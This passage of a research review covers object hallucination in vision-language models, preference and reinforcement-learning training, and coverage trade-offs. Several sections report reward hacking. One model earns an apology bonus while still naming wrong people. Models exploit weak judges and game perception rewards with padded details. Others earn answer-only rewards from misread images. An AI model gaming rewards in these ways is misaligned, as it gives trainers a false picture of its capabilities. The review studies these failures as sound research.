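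RLAIF-V lowered the log-probability of real objects by 2.7 on average and of false objects by 6.9. This made a typical real object about 15 times less probable and a typical false one about 1,000 times less probable. With the wrong photograph, the gap between the two reductions shrank from 4.2 to 0.85, so most of RLAIF-V's ability to separate real from false objects depended on the image. The large drop for real objects is also consistent with its loss of coverage.

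For CHAIR-DPO, the gap was 0.52 with either the right or the wrong photograph. For CSR, it was 0.32 with the right one and 0.51 with the wrong one. These two models didn't need the right image to apply whatever they had learned about false objects in this text. However, the replay can miss improvement in a model that avoids an invented bench by starting a different sentence, because that model would show little change on the word "bench" once the original sentence was in place.

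RLAIF-V did less well on yes-or-no questions. On the random version of POPE, its accuracy was 82.8%, compared with 88.4% for the original model, and its share of yes answers fell from 40.6% to 33.5%. Lee then shifted the original model's threshold for saying yes until it gave as many yes answers as each trained model. After this shift, the original model's accuracy was within 0.8 points of that of each of the four trained models on all three versions of POPE. This suggests that preference training changed little besides how readily the models said yes to these questions.

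### Can the missing objects come back?

If the trained models named fewer objects only because they stopped too soon, longer descriptions should restore the lost coverage. To test this, Lee made the end-of-text marker less likely and kept only the settings at which fewer than 5% of descriptions reached the length limit. On COCO, RLAIF-V recovered 2% of its lost coverage, CHAIR-DPO 9% and CSR 4%. On AMBER, they recovered between 8% and 24%.

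Between 94% and 96% of the added object mentions repeated a category already in the description. For example, RLAIF-V added a closing remark about a bride and groom enjoying their cake after it had mentioned the people and the cake. HA-DPO, which had lost only 4.5 points of coverage, recovered more than half of that loss. However, it fully matched the original model's coverage only when its descriptions were so long that 61% of those for COCO hit the 512-token limit.

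The original model's description of the same image named about half of the real categories that the other three models missed, so Lee used it to restore them. For each category named only in the original description, a program looks up the probability the original model assigned to the word. If that probability is above a threshold, the program adds a sentence such as "There is also a handbag in the image" to the trained model's description, without checking the image again.

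On the second COCO set, this raised RLAIF-V's coverage from 66.4% to 79.2%, close to the original model's 80.1%. The share of distinct categories that were false rose from 8.4% to 21.6%, compared with 26.9% for the original. CHAIR-DPO and CSR ended at 25.0% and 25.8%, losing nearly all of their improvement. Only 41% to 45% of the added categories were really in the images. In one case, the original model had described a parking lot that wasn't in the image. The program correctly added a truck that RLAIF-V had missed, but also added a car and a fire hydrant from the invented scene.

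Restoring only part of the lost coverage works better than restoring nearly all of it. Halfway between the trained and the original coverage, the false share for RLAIF-V was 12.1%, compared with 17.5% for the original model with early stopping. CHAIR-DPO had a similar advantage, while CSR's could be due to chance. Near full coverage, only RLAIF-V still had a measurable advantage over early stopping, of 3.1 points. Combining a cautious description with a more detailed one therefore recovers some detail with a lower false share than either model achieves alone at the same coverage, but it doesn't resolve the uncertainty about doubtful objects.

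### Training a model to stop

In *Less is More*, Yue, Zhang and Jin (2024) had already trained models to stop, without using preference pairs. They argue that LLaVA's training descriptions contain more detail than the model can make out. Whenever a description continues past the point where the model would have stopped, ordinary training lowers the probability of the end-of-text marker at that point, so the model learns to keep going.

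Their remedy changes one step of supervised fine-tuning. Where the example continues with an ordinary word $y$, the marker no longer takes part in the calculation of the word's probability:

$$p_y = \frac{\exp(z_y)}{\sum_{j \neq \text{end}} \exp(z_j)}$$

Here $z_j$ is the model's score for token $j$. Raising the probability of the next word then no longer lowers the marker's score. Where the example ends, training still raises that score.

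With LLaVA-1.5 7B, the share of COCO descriptions with a false object fell from 50.0% to 36.8%, while coverage fell from 77.1% to 74.3% and the average length from 101 to 76. The original LLaVA improved less and lost more coverage, with its rate falling from 35.4% to 27.0% and its coverage from 64.8% to 57.1%. MiniGPT-v2's rate fell from 38.0% to 27.0% and its descriptions became much shorter, but it lost no coverage. The text it dropped had therefore contained almost no real objects that weren't named elsewhere in the description.

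Yue and colleagues believe that the model stops when its text covers what it can perceive. The end marker became more probable when they added noise to an image, and less probable when they placed a second image beside the first or hid part of the text already written, so the decision to stop does respond to the image. But the new loss mainly makes the marker more probable, which would shorten descriptions even if the model couldn't tell when they were complete. Better evidence is that the trained model achieved a better trade-off between hallucination and coverage than cutting descriptions off at a fixed proportion of their length.

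### Methods that leave the model unchanged

The same trade-off appears in methods that change how a model picks its words without changing its parameters. Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, tested six of these methods on three models with 7 billion parameters. On LLaVA-1.5, a method called CEI lowered the share of COCO descriptions with a false object from 46.6% to 31.0%, but coverage fell from 79.6% to 68.6%. Two methods meant to strengthen the influence of the image, VCD and M3ID, slightly raised coverage on this model but also raised the share of descriptions with a false object to more than half.

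Fazli and colleagues describe the pattern as risk suppression, meaning the model makes fewer claims about the image instead of better ones. For LLaVA-NeXT, they report that hallucination and coverage correlate at 0.73 on COCO and 0.70 on AMBER. Each correlation uses seven points, the original model and the six methods, so it could still be due to chance.

Their claim that no method improved LLaVA-NeXT on both measures is also slightly too strong. CAAC lowered LLaVA-NeXT's hallucination rate on COCO from 33.0% to 30.0%, while coverage stayed level (64.7% before, 64.8% after). On AMBER, it lowered LLaVA-1.5's rate from 31.3% to 23.0% and reduced coverage by only 0.4 points. These are good trade-offs, quite different from CEI's result on COCO. Naming fewer objects explains much of what such methods achieve, but the amount varies so much that both hallucination rate and coverage need to be reported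 for each method and test.

Fazli and colleagues also ran the methods on MMStar, a multiple-choice test that a model can't pass by saying little. On questions about fine visual detail, accuracy fell in 14 of 18 combinations of model and method. With 250 questions per category, most of the individual changes are small enough to be noise, but if the methods improved the models' use of the image, accuracy should have risen more often than it fell.

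### When leaving an object out is the right choice

Yue and colleagues call the lost coverage a beneficial compromise, because the model guesses less about things it can't make out. Someone who can't see the photograph can still learn about a missing object by asking a follow-up question, but they have no way to notice an invented one.

Lee's figures give this reply some support. Only 39% to 42% of the categories that the original model named and a trained model left out were in the image, compared with 73% of all the categories the original model named. If an omitted object has a 40% chance of being in the image, naming it is worthwhile only when a correct mention helps the user at least 1.5 times as much as a false one harms them. That may be true for a photo archive that people search by keyword, but it probably isn't for someone relying on a description to cross a room, unless the omitted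 object is in their way.

Human ratings suggest that people want descriptions to be both accurate and complete. In *Painting with Words*, Ye, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had experienced annotators rate 500 descriptions, then compared the ratings with automatic scores. DCScore, their own measure of accuracy and completeness together, had a correlation of 0.66 with the ratings. The RLAIF-V score, which checks for false claims, reached 0.35, and Faithscore, another accuracy measure, reached 0.19. DCScore also used long reference descriptions written by people, so measuring completeness doesn't explain the whole gap. With short COCO-style references, its correlation was still 0.55. However, these annotators were judging descriptions in general, and people who depend on descriptions might weigh errors more heavily.

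### Paying for detail as well as accuracy

If a reward for accuracy alone makes models say less, one remedy is to reward detail too, as Ye and colleagues did with FeedQuill. Like RLAIF-V, FeedQuill splits answers into single claims and uses open vision-language models to check each one. One reward model learns to score descriptions higher when a larger fraction of their claims are correct, and a second learns to score them higher when they contain more claims. PPO then trains the policy on the sum of the two scores.

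They tested the trained models on DecapBench, the benchmark that later served to evaluate *VCap*. It uses DCScore to compare a description with one of 400 detailed human-curated references. Let $P$ be the claims in the description, $P_{\text{true}}$ the correct ones, $O$ the claims in the reference, and $Q$ the claims that the two share. Accuracy and completeness are

$$s_p = \frac{|P_{\text{true}}|}{|P|}, \qquad s_r = \frac{|Q| + |P_{\text{true}} \setminus Q|}{|O| + |P_{\text{true}} \setminus Q|}$$

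where $P_{\text{true}} \setminus Q$ contains the correct claims that the reference lacks. Suppose the reference makes ten claims, and a description makes eight, of which six are correct and five of those match the reference. Its accuracy is 6/8, or 75%, and its completeness is 6/11, or 55%. A true detail missing from the reference, such as a cup in the background, raises both values. DCScore combines them in an F1 score, calculated once for all claims and once for purely descriptive ones, and takes the average.

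The results for LLaVA-1.5 show that neither reward was enough alone.

| Reward | DecapBench, 7B | DecapBench, 13B |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 24.5 | 25.6 |
| Fraction of correct claims | 25.2 | 26.2 |
| Number of claims | 10.0 | 15.1 |
| Both | 34.5 | 37.7 |

Rewarding only the number of claims more than halved the smaller model's score, as one would expect if it learned to add claims regardless of the image. Rewarding only the fraction barely helped. Rewarding both also reduced the share of the smaller model's descriptions with a false object on CHAIR from 47.8% to 5.1%, compared with 8.5% for RLAIF-V in the same table. RLAIF-V scored 28.2 on DecapBench, while CSR and HA-DPO scored slightly below the untrained model.

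This is encouraging but inconclusive evidence that a model can become more accurate without becoming less informative. The comparison doesn't include coverage of COCO objects, so we can't place the 5.1% on Lee's curve. FeedQuill's reward and DecapBench also both split text into claims and ask a model about each, so some of the improvement may be specific to that procedure.

The second reward has a weakness in principle as well, because it counts false claims along with true ones. Take a simplified version in which the total reward is the correct fraction $f$ plus $\lambda$ for each of the $N$ claims. Adding a claim that is true with probability $p$ then raises the expected reward when

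$$p > f - \lambda(N+1)$$

With $f = 0.9$ and $\lambda = 0.03$, the threshold is 60% for a description with nine claims and zero for one with 29, so any guess raises the reward once a description is long enough. If only correct claims earned the bonus, the condition would be $p > f/(1 + \lambda(N+1))$, and the thresholds would be 69% and 47%. The threshold would still fall as descriptions grow, but far more slowly. Lee recommends rewards of this kind, or preference pairs in which both answers have similar coverage. The topic-level rewriting by He and colleagues already comes close to providing such pairs.

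*CapRL* (2025) has a language model read the description without seeing the image and answer multiple-choice questions about the image. The policy gets a higher reward when the answers are right. A description that leaves out a fork fails a question about the fork, but an invented bench lowers the reward only if it leads to a wrong answer, so the reward protects coverage more directly than accuracy. The 8.4% average improvement that *CapRL* reports measures how informative the descriptions are, not how often they hallucinate. Its successor, *CapRL++* (2026), keeps the question format partly because general-purpose judges have biases that can make descriptions too long or too short.

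*RubiCap* (2026) gives the judge a separate list of criteria for each image, drawn from points on which several models agree and from errors in the policy's own description. In a blind ranking, its 7-billion-parameter model had the lowest penalty for hallucination and the highest accuracy, ahead of models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. *VCap* is still the best example of measuring accuracy and completeness separately, and its first round of training improved both.

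## Does reinforcement learning on checkable answers keep models tied to the image?

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers does not by itself keep a model tied to the image, because a model rewarded only for correct final answers can earn full reward with a false description of the image. In one experiment, a small open model trained with blank grey images improved about half as much on geometry problems as it did when trained with the real images. Training can teach a model to look more closely at the image when the answer can be found only there, but the best evidence for this comes from synthetic plots, not photographs.

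### Rewarding only the final answer

Since 2025 researchers have increasingly trained vision-language models on questions with known answers, such as geometry problems and questions about charts. The model writes out its reasoning, which usually includes what it sees in the image, and then gives an answer. A program compares that answer with the correct one. This is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *HopChain* (2026) gives the basic reward for a response $o$ when the correct answer is $a$:

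$$R(o, a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer in } o \text{ is equivalent to } a \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Wang and colleagues argue that models can still hack verifiable rewards, because the program that checks the answer ignores how the model reached it, so a lucky guess scores the same as an answer based on looking carefully at the image. People often assume that these rewards resist hacking because fluent writing can't raise the program's score as it can raise a reward model's.

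Most of this work uses GRPO, in which the model writes several responses to each question. Response $i$, with reward $r_i$, gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

If two of five responses are right, each right one has an advantage of about 1.2 and each wrong one about −0.8. As *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (2026) points out, every token in a response gets the same credit. If a right response mentions a bench that isn't in the picture, training makes that mention more probable along with the rest of the response.

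The basic reward also gives no credit for admitting uncertainty. "I can't tell from the image" scores 0, the same as a wrong answer, while a random guess among four options scores 0.25 on average. This is the case in the earlier calculation about guessing where wrong answers carry no penalty.

*Perception-R1* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from geometry. A circle with centre G and radius 26 has a chord DF. The line GE is 10 long and meets the chord at a right angle, and the task is to find the length of DE. The correct working is $\sqrt{26^2 - 10^2} = 24$. A model trained with RLVR also answered 24, but it used a line RG that isn't in the figure and gave DG a length of 24, although DG is a radius and must be 26. Because the final answer matches, the response earns full reward, and further training would make the invented line more likely.

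### Right answers from wrong descriptions

To find out how common such cases are, Xiao and colleagues trained two open models on Geometry3K, a collection of geometry problems, with rewards for right answers and correct formatting. Annotators read the models' responses to 50 other problems and marked any perception error that mattered to the solution.

| Model | Problems with correct perception | Right answers when perception was correct | Right answers when perception was wrong |
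|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B, before | 19 of 50 | 15 of 19 | 4 of 31 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, after | 23 of 50 | 23 of 23 | 5 of 27 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before | 22 of 50 | 19 of 22 | 11 of 28 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, after | 24 of 50 | 23 of 24 | 15 of 26 |

After training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 38 problems correctly, up from 30, but it read the figure correctly in only two more. When it misread the figure, it still answered correctly 58% of the time, compared with 39% before training. The older model improved mostly by reasoning better about figures it had read correctly.

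Xiao and colleagues conclude that RLVR fails to improve perception, because a significance test found no difference for either model. But the test had little chance of finding one, since only six problems changed status in each comparison and all six would have had to change in the same direction to reach significance. Correct perception did increase slightly in both models, so the results show only that answers improved faster than perception.

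### Training with the pictures removed

In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested more directly what the images contribute. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-VL-3B on Geometry3K with GRPO, changing only what accompanied each question during training. They then evaluated all the models on the same test with real images.

| Training input besides the question | Accuracy | Share of the real-image gain |
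|---|---|---|
| No training | 17.5% | – |
| Real image | 41.3% | 100% |
| Text derived from the image | 34.6% | 72% |
| Nothing | 31.2% | 57% |
| Grey canvas | 30.0% | 52% |

Training the 7-billion-parameter version of the model on grey canvases produced 78% of the gain from training on real images. Learning to format answers correctly doesn't explain this, because training on grey canvases still produced 51% of the gain on questions where the untrained 3-billion-parameter model already gave a readable answer.

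These models still used images. When Ye and colleagues removed the pictures from the test, no version scored more than five points above the untrained model. The models trained without pictures seem to have learned to reason better with what they could already see. An improvement on a visual benchmark can therefore depend on the image even if the model has learned nothing new about how to look at images.

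Ye and colleagues also tested models on pairs of coordinate plots, a kind of test the masked-object benchmarks lacked. The two plots in a pair share a question but differ in one visual fact, and the model gets credit only if it answers correctly for both. A model that ignored the image would give the same answer twice and score zero. Training on real images raised the 3-billion-parameter model's score for finding a named point by only 1.8 percentage points, too little to distinguish from no change.

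Longer training made this skill worse. In two runs of 400 steps, which also updated the image encoder, the share of plot pairs that the model got right fell from 45.5% to 40.7% and 41.3%. Accuracy on Geometry3K rose from 17.5% to 43.6% and 45.3% in the same runs, so the benchmark alone would not have shown the decline.

The larger model is a counterexample. Its score on the plot pairs rose by 3.5 points after ordinary training on real images, a small but probably real gain. Model size, training length and whether the encoder changes all seem to matter, but the experiments don't fully separate their effects. The experiments also concern points on plots, so they don't measure how often RLVR makes models invent objects in photographs.

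### Do reasoning models hallucinate more?

*More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight reasoning models with the Qwen2.5-VL models they were built from on five tests of perception and hallucination, including MMHal-Bench. The reasoning models did worse at both 3 and 7 billion parameters. On four of the tests, the original models did best, models trained with reinforcement learning alone came second, and models that had first imitated examples of reasoning came last.

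Their own benchmark, RH-Bench, shows a similar order among the larger models. On its 500 perception questions, the four 7-billion-parameter models trained only with reinforcement learning scored 60.3% to 63.3%, while the two that had supervised fine-tuning first scored 55.7% and 59.2%. Among the three smaller models, however, the one with supervised fine-tuning scored 50.6%, between the other two at 48.7% and 52.8%.

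Some of the damage may therefore come from imitation rather than the reward. That would fit the earlier finding that imitating GPT-4V's long descriptions made RLHF-V invent more objects. But the eight models also differ in their training data, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not retrain any of them under controlled conditions.

Longer reasoning did not always increase hallucination. Liu and colleagues adjusted the models' internal states to make their reasoning longer or shorter. Accuracy generally rose with length at first and then fell, peaking earlier on perception tests than on maths problems. Leaving the reasoning empty lowered accuracy on both.

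Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. Their reasoning models give less attention to the image and more to the instructions, and the image's share shrinks further as reasoning gets longer. This is suggestive, but attention weights add up to one, so a longer text tends to reduce the image's share even if the model still uses the relevant visual information. The five tests also include counting and general visual questions, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean more invented objects.

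A hallucination count also may not reflect a change in the kind of error. If training removed only the errors that people notice easily, the remaining ones would be harder to catch. *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (2026) studies models trained with DAPO, another reinforcement learning method, and separates hallucinations that a user can easily reject from elusive ones. Calling a boat "wooden" is elusive if the image doesn't show clearly what the boat is made of. The study uses 2,728 examples to test a reward that accounts for how hard hallucinations are to check, and reports fewer elusive hallucinations in three models.

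### A reward for saying sorry

In *Object Hallucination-Free Reinforcement Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, Jia, Lin and colleagues (2026) provide a clear case of a reward computed by a program going wrong, although it concerns faces. They wanted models to forget three public figures and still recognise seven others. When a model was shown a face it was meant to forget, the reward subtracted 0.6 each time the response gave the person's name and added 0.5 if the response contained the word "sorry".

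Qwen3-VL-4B learned to earn the bonus without refusing. In one example it gave a wrong name, took it back, looked again and apologised. A response like this earns 0.5, the same as an honest refusal, if it avoids the forbidden name.

Before any training, this model confidently gave a wrong name for 66.0% of the faces it was supposed to forget. Jia and colleagues say that GRPO alone triggers severe hallucination in the model, but the rate after GRPO was 58.3%, so the reward mostly failed to remove an existing problem. GRPO can reinforce a refusal only if the model sometimes writes one. When they first trained the model on examples of refusal and then used GRPO, the rate fell to 1.0%. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which had given wrong names only 3.7% of the time, needed no such examples, and GRPO alone brought its rate to zero.

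A second experiment is closer to object hallucination. Jia and colleagues tried to make Qwen2.5-VL-3B forget dogs and elephants. They first fine-tuned it on captions that named other animals, after which 29.0% of its captions for pictures of dogs and elephants confidently named the wrong animal. GRPO with a penalty for "dog" and a reward for "animal" reduced the rate to 0.25%. Without the reward for "animal", it was still 27.0%. Like human labels that mark errors without correcting them, a penalty on a word gives the model no information about what it should say instead.

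### Rewarding the description as well

One repair is to reward correct perception separately. For Perception-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved problems from Geometry3K, and a language model extracted short statements about the figure from the solutions with right answers, for example that GE is 10. During training, another language model checks which of these statements the response reflects. With $m$ statements, and $o_j = 1$ if the response reflects statement $j$ accurately, the perception reward is

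$$r_v = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} o_j$$

Xiao and colleagues add this perception reward to the rewards for the answer and the format, along with a penalty for repetition. Training on 1,442 problems raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on MathVerse, a test of maths problems with diagrams, from 47.4% to 54.3%. Answer-only training reached 51.3%, or 53.0% with the repetition penalty, so the perception reward accounts for perhaps 1.3 points. On the 50 problems annotators had checked, the number the model perceived correctly rose from 22 to 30, compared with 24 after answer-only training. This is better evidence that the reward works as intended, though the significance test compared the new model only with the untrained one.

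The perception reward measures coverage more than accuracy. If a response includes three of four statements and also invents the line RG, it scores 0.75, and removing RG wouldn't raise the score. A model could therefore raise its score by listing many plausible details, even if some are false.

Xiao and colleagues observed other kinds of gaming. Without the penalty, responses became more repetitive. When a weak 7-billion-parameter language model was the judge, the perception reward rose quickly and levelled off early. The trained model scored lower on MathVerse than it had before training (46.1% against 47.4%), and also did worse on another maths test. They also tried a vision-language model as the judge, without the extracted statements, and attribute the weaker results to reward hacking.

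Random mistakes were much less harmful. When Xiao and colleagues reversed 20% of the judge's verdicts at random, the trained model still did better on average than one with answer-only training. A model can learn to exploit the mistakes a weak judge makes consistently, but not random ones.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-SR1*, avoid a separate judge. Their model first writes a description $c$ of everything in the image that the question $q$ requires, then reasons and answers. In a second pass, the same model gets the question and the description but no image. The description earns a reward if this second answer $\hat{a}$ matches the correct answer $a^*$:

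$$r_{\text{visual}} = \mathbf{1}[\hat{a} = a^*], \qquad \hat{a} = f_\theta(c, q)$$

Suppose the question is how many forks are on the table. A description that mentions only the plate and the broccoli probably fails the second pass, and one that lists two forks passes if two is correct. The extra pass adds fairly little training time. Twenty steps for a 7-billion-parameter model took about 13 hours, compared with 10.5 for ordinary GRPO.

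A description can pass without being true. If the model works out or guesses the answer early, it can write that answer into the description and pass whenever it is right. A description that includes an invented bench can also pass if the question is about forks. If the question's wording gives the answer away, even an empty description would pass. These weaknesses follow from the formula and are not observed failures. Li and colleagues report fewer hallucinations and less reliance on language shortcuts, but ruling out leaked answers would require checking the descriptions against the images.

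The way the method assigns credit is also puzzling. As printed, the formulas apply the visual reward to the tokens of the second pass, which contain the reasoning and the answer, while the description's tokens get credit from the first answer. If the formulas are correct, the visual reward would mainly train the model to answer from descriptions rather than to write better ones. But this may be a notation error.

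*VTPerception-R1* (2025) notes that removing the perception reward from Vision-SR1 consistently lowered performance. Its own method rewards responses for covering key details in the image and the question's text, and for reasoning that is consistent with both. As with Perception-R1, a model can earn the visual reward by covering the right details and still add wrong ones. The consistency reward could catch an added object that affects the reasoning, but a model can also reason consistently from a false description.

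The process reward models mentioned earlier give feedback on intermediate steps, so an invented step could lose credit even when the answer is right. This addresses the equal-credit problem, but it also reintroduces a learned judge, with the risk that Xiao and colleagues found in weak judges.

### Questions that only the image can answer

Ye and colleagues kept the reward the same but changed the questions so that the model had to locate the evidence before it could answer. One of their plots has eight labelled points, and the model has to give the x-coordinate of the lowest one, which the question doesn't identify by its label. A twin plot has an identically worded question, but that point has moved sideways, which changes the answer from −1 to 6.

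As with reversed preference pairs for the invented fork, a habit that ignores the image can't be right for both twins. Difficulty matters too, because GRPO learns about correctness only when some responses in a group are right and others wrong. If each of five responses has probability $p$ of being right, the chance of a mixed group is

$$1 - p^5 - (1-p)^5$$

This is 94% when $p$ is 0.5 but only 23% when $p$ is 0.95.

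After 100 steps, Qwen2.5-VL-7B found and read the right point in 87.5% of new plots, up from 42.5%, although these had 20 points and the training plots had at most 12. When it was trained with grey canvases, it gained essentially nothing. The skill carried over to the separate test with named points, where it got 94.8% of pairs right, up from 76.8%. The image encoder stayed frozen throughout, so the model had learned to make better use of visual information it was already receiving.

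Much of this gain disappeared when Ye and colleagues added a caption containing the answer to each training prompt. The model earned nearly full reward, but its gain on new plots after 30 steps was 12.0 points instead of 32.3. It still received the image but could rely on it less because the answer was in the caption. This is direct evidence that a reward for finding visual evidence becomes much less effective when the text supplies the same facts.

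Training on plots alone also lowered accuracy on ordinary visual questions, from 50.9% for the untrained model to 41.9% after 30 steps. A mixture with one third plots kept accuracy at 51.9% and still produced over 80% of the gain in finding points. Training only on ordinary questions raised accuracy to 54.8% but didn't make the model better at finding points.

Twin images would be harder to make from photographs. For a question about a fork, the twin would show the same dinner table without the fork, and the edit must not leave a visible patch that reveals the answer. Ye and colleagues leave natural images to later work.

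### Leading commercial models

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported a test that removed the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts from scientific papers, and counted how often its models still answered confidently. Its earlier reasoning model o3 did so 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

The o3 result is what we would expect if training never rewarded the model for saying that something is missing. But OpenAI has not published the rewards or training data for either model, so the result doesn't show that the reward was the cause. GPT-5's improvement could come from a better reward, from training examples that point out missing images, or from something else. The test also only measures whether a model detects that an image is missing, so a model could pass it every time and still describe objects that aren't in the photos it is given, such as a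 fork at a dinner.

Independent evidence is mixed. Xiao and colleagues checked 100 problems that Gemini 2.5 Pro had answered correctly and found small perception errors in only 4. In the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B, more than a third of the correct answers relied on a serious misreading of the image. The problems and the standard for an error differed, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but the stronger model's correct answers seem to come with correct perception much more often. Models do worse on long captions. In the VCap study, people confirmed false statements in GPT-5.4's captions. Seed 2.0 Pro's captions contained fewer than half as many, but nobody can attribute that difference to the models' rewards without knowing how they were trained.

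Outsiders can remove the images from a benchmark and see how far a commercial model's accuracy falls, but they need to allow for guessing. Ye and colleagues do this by subtracting the chance score:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{accuracy without images} - \text{chance}}{\text{accuracy with images} - \text{chance}}$$

Without the images, the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-3B kept 83% of its raw accuracy on BLINK, a test of visual perception, and 85% on the multiple-choice part of MathVerse. Correcting for lucky guesses among the answer options lowers these figures to 27% on BLINK and 66% on MathVerse.

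Such a test shows how much a model's answers depend on the image, but not what the model learned from its training. The models that Ye and colleagues trained on grey canvases instead of real images still needed real images at test time. Finding out what the training images contributed requires training the same model with and without them, which only the developer can do for a closed commercial model.
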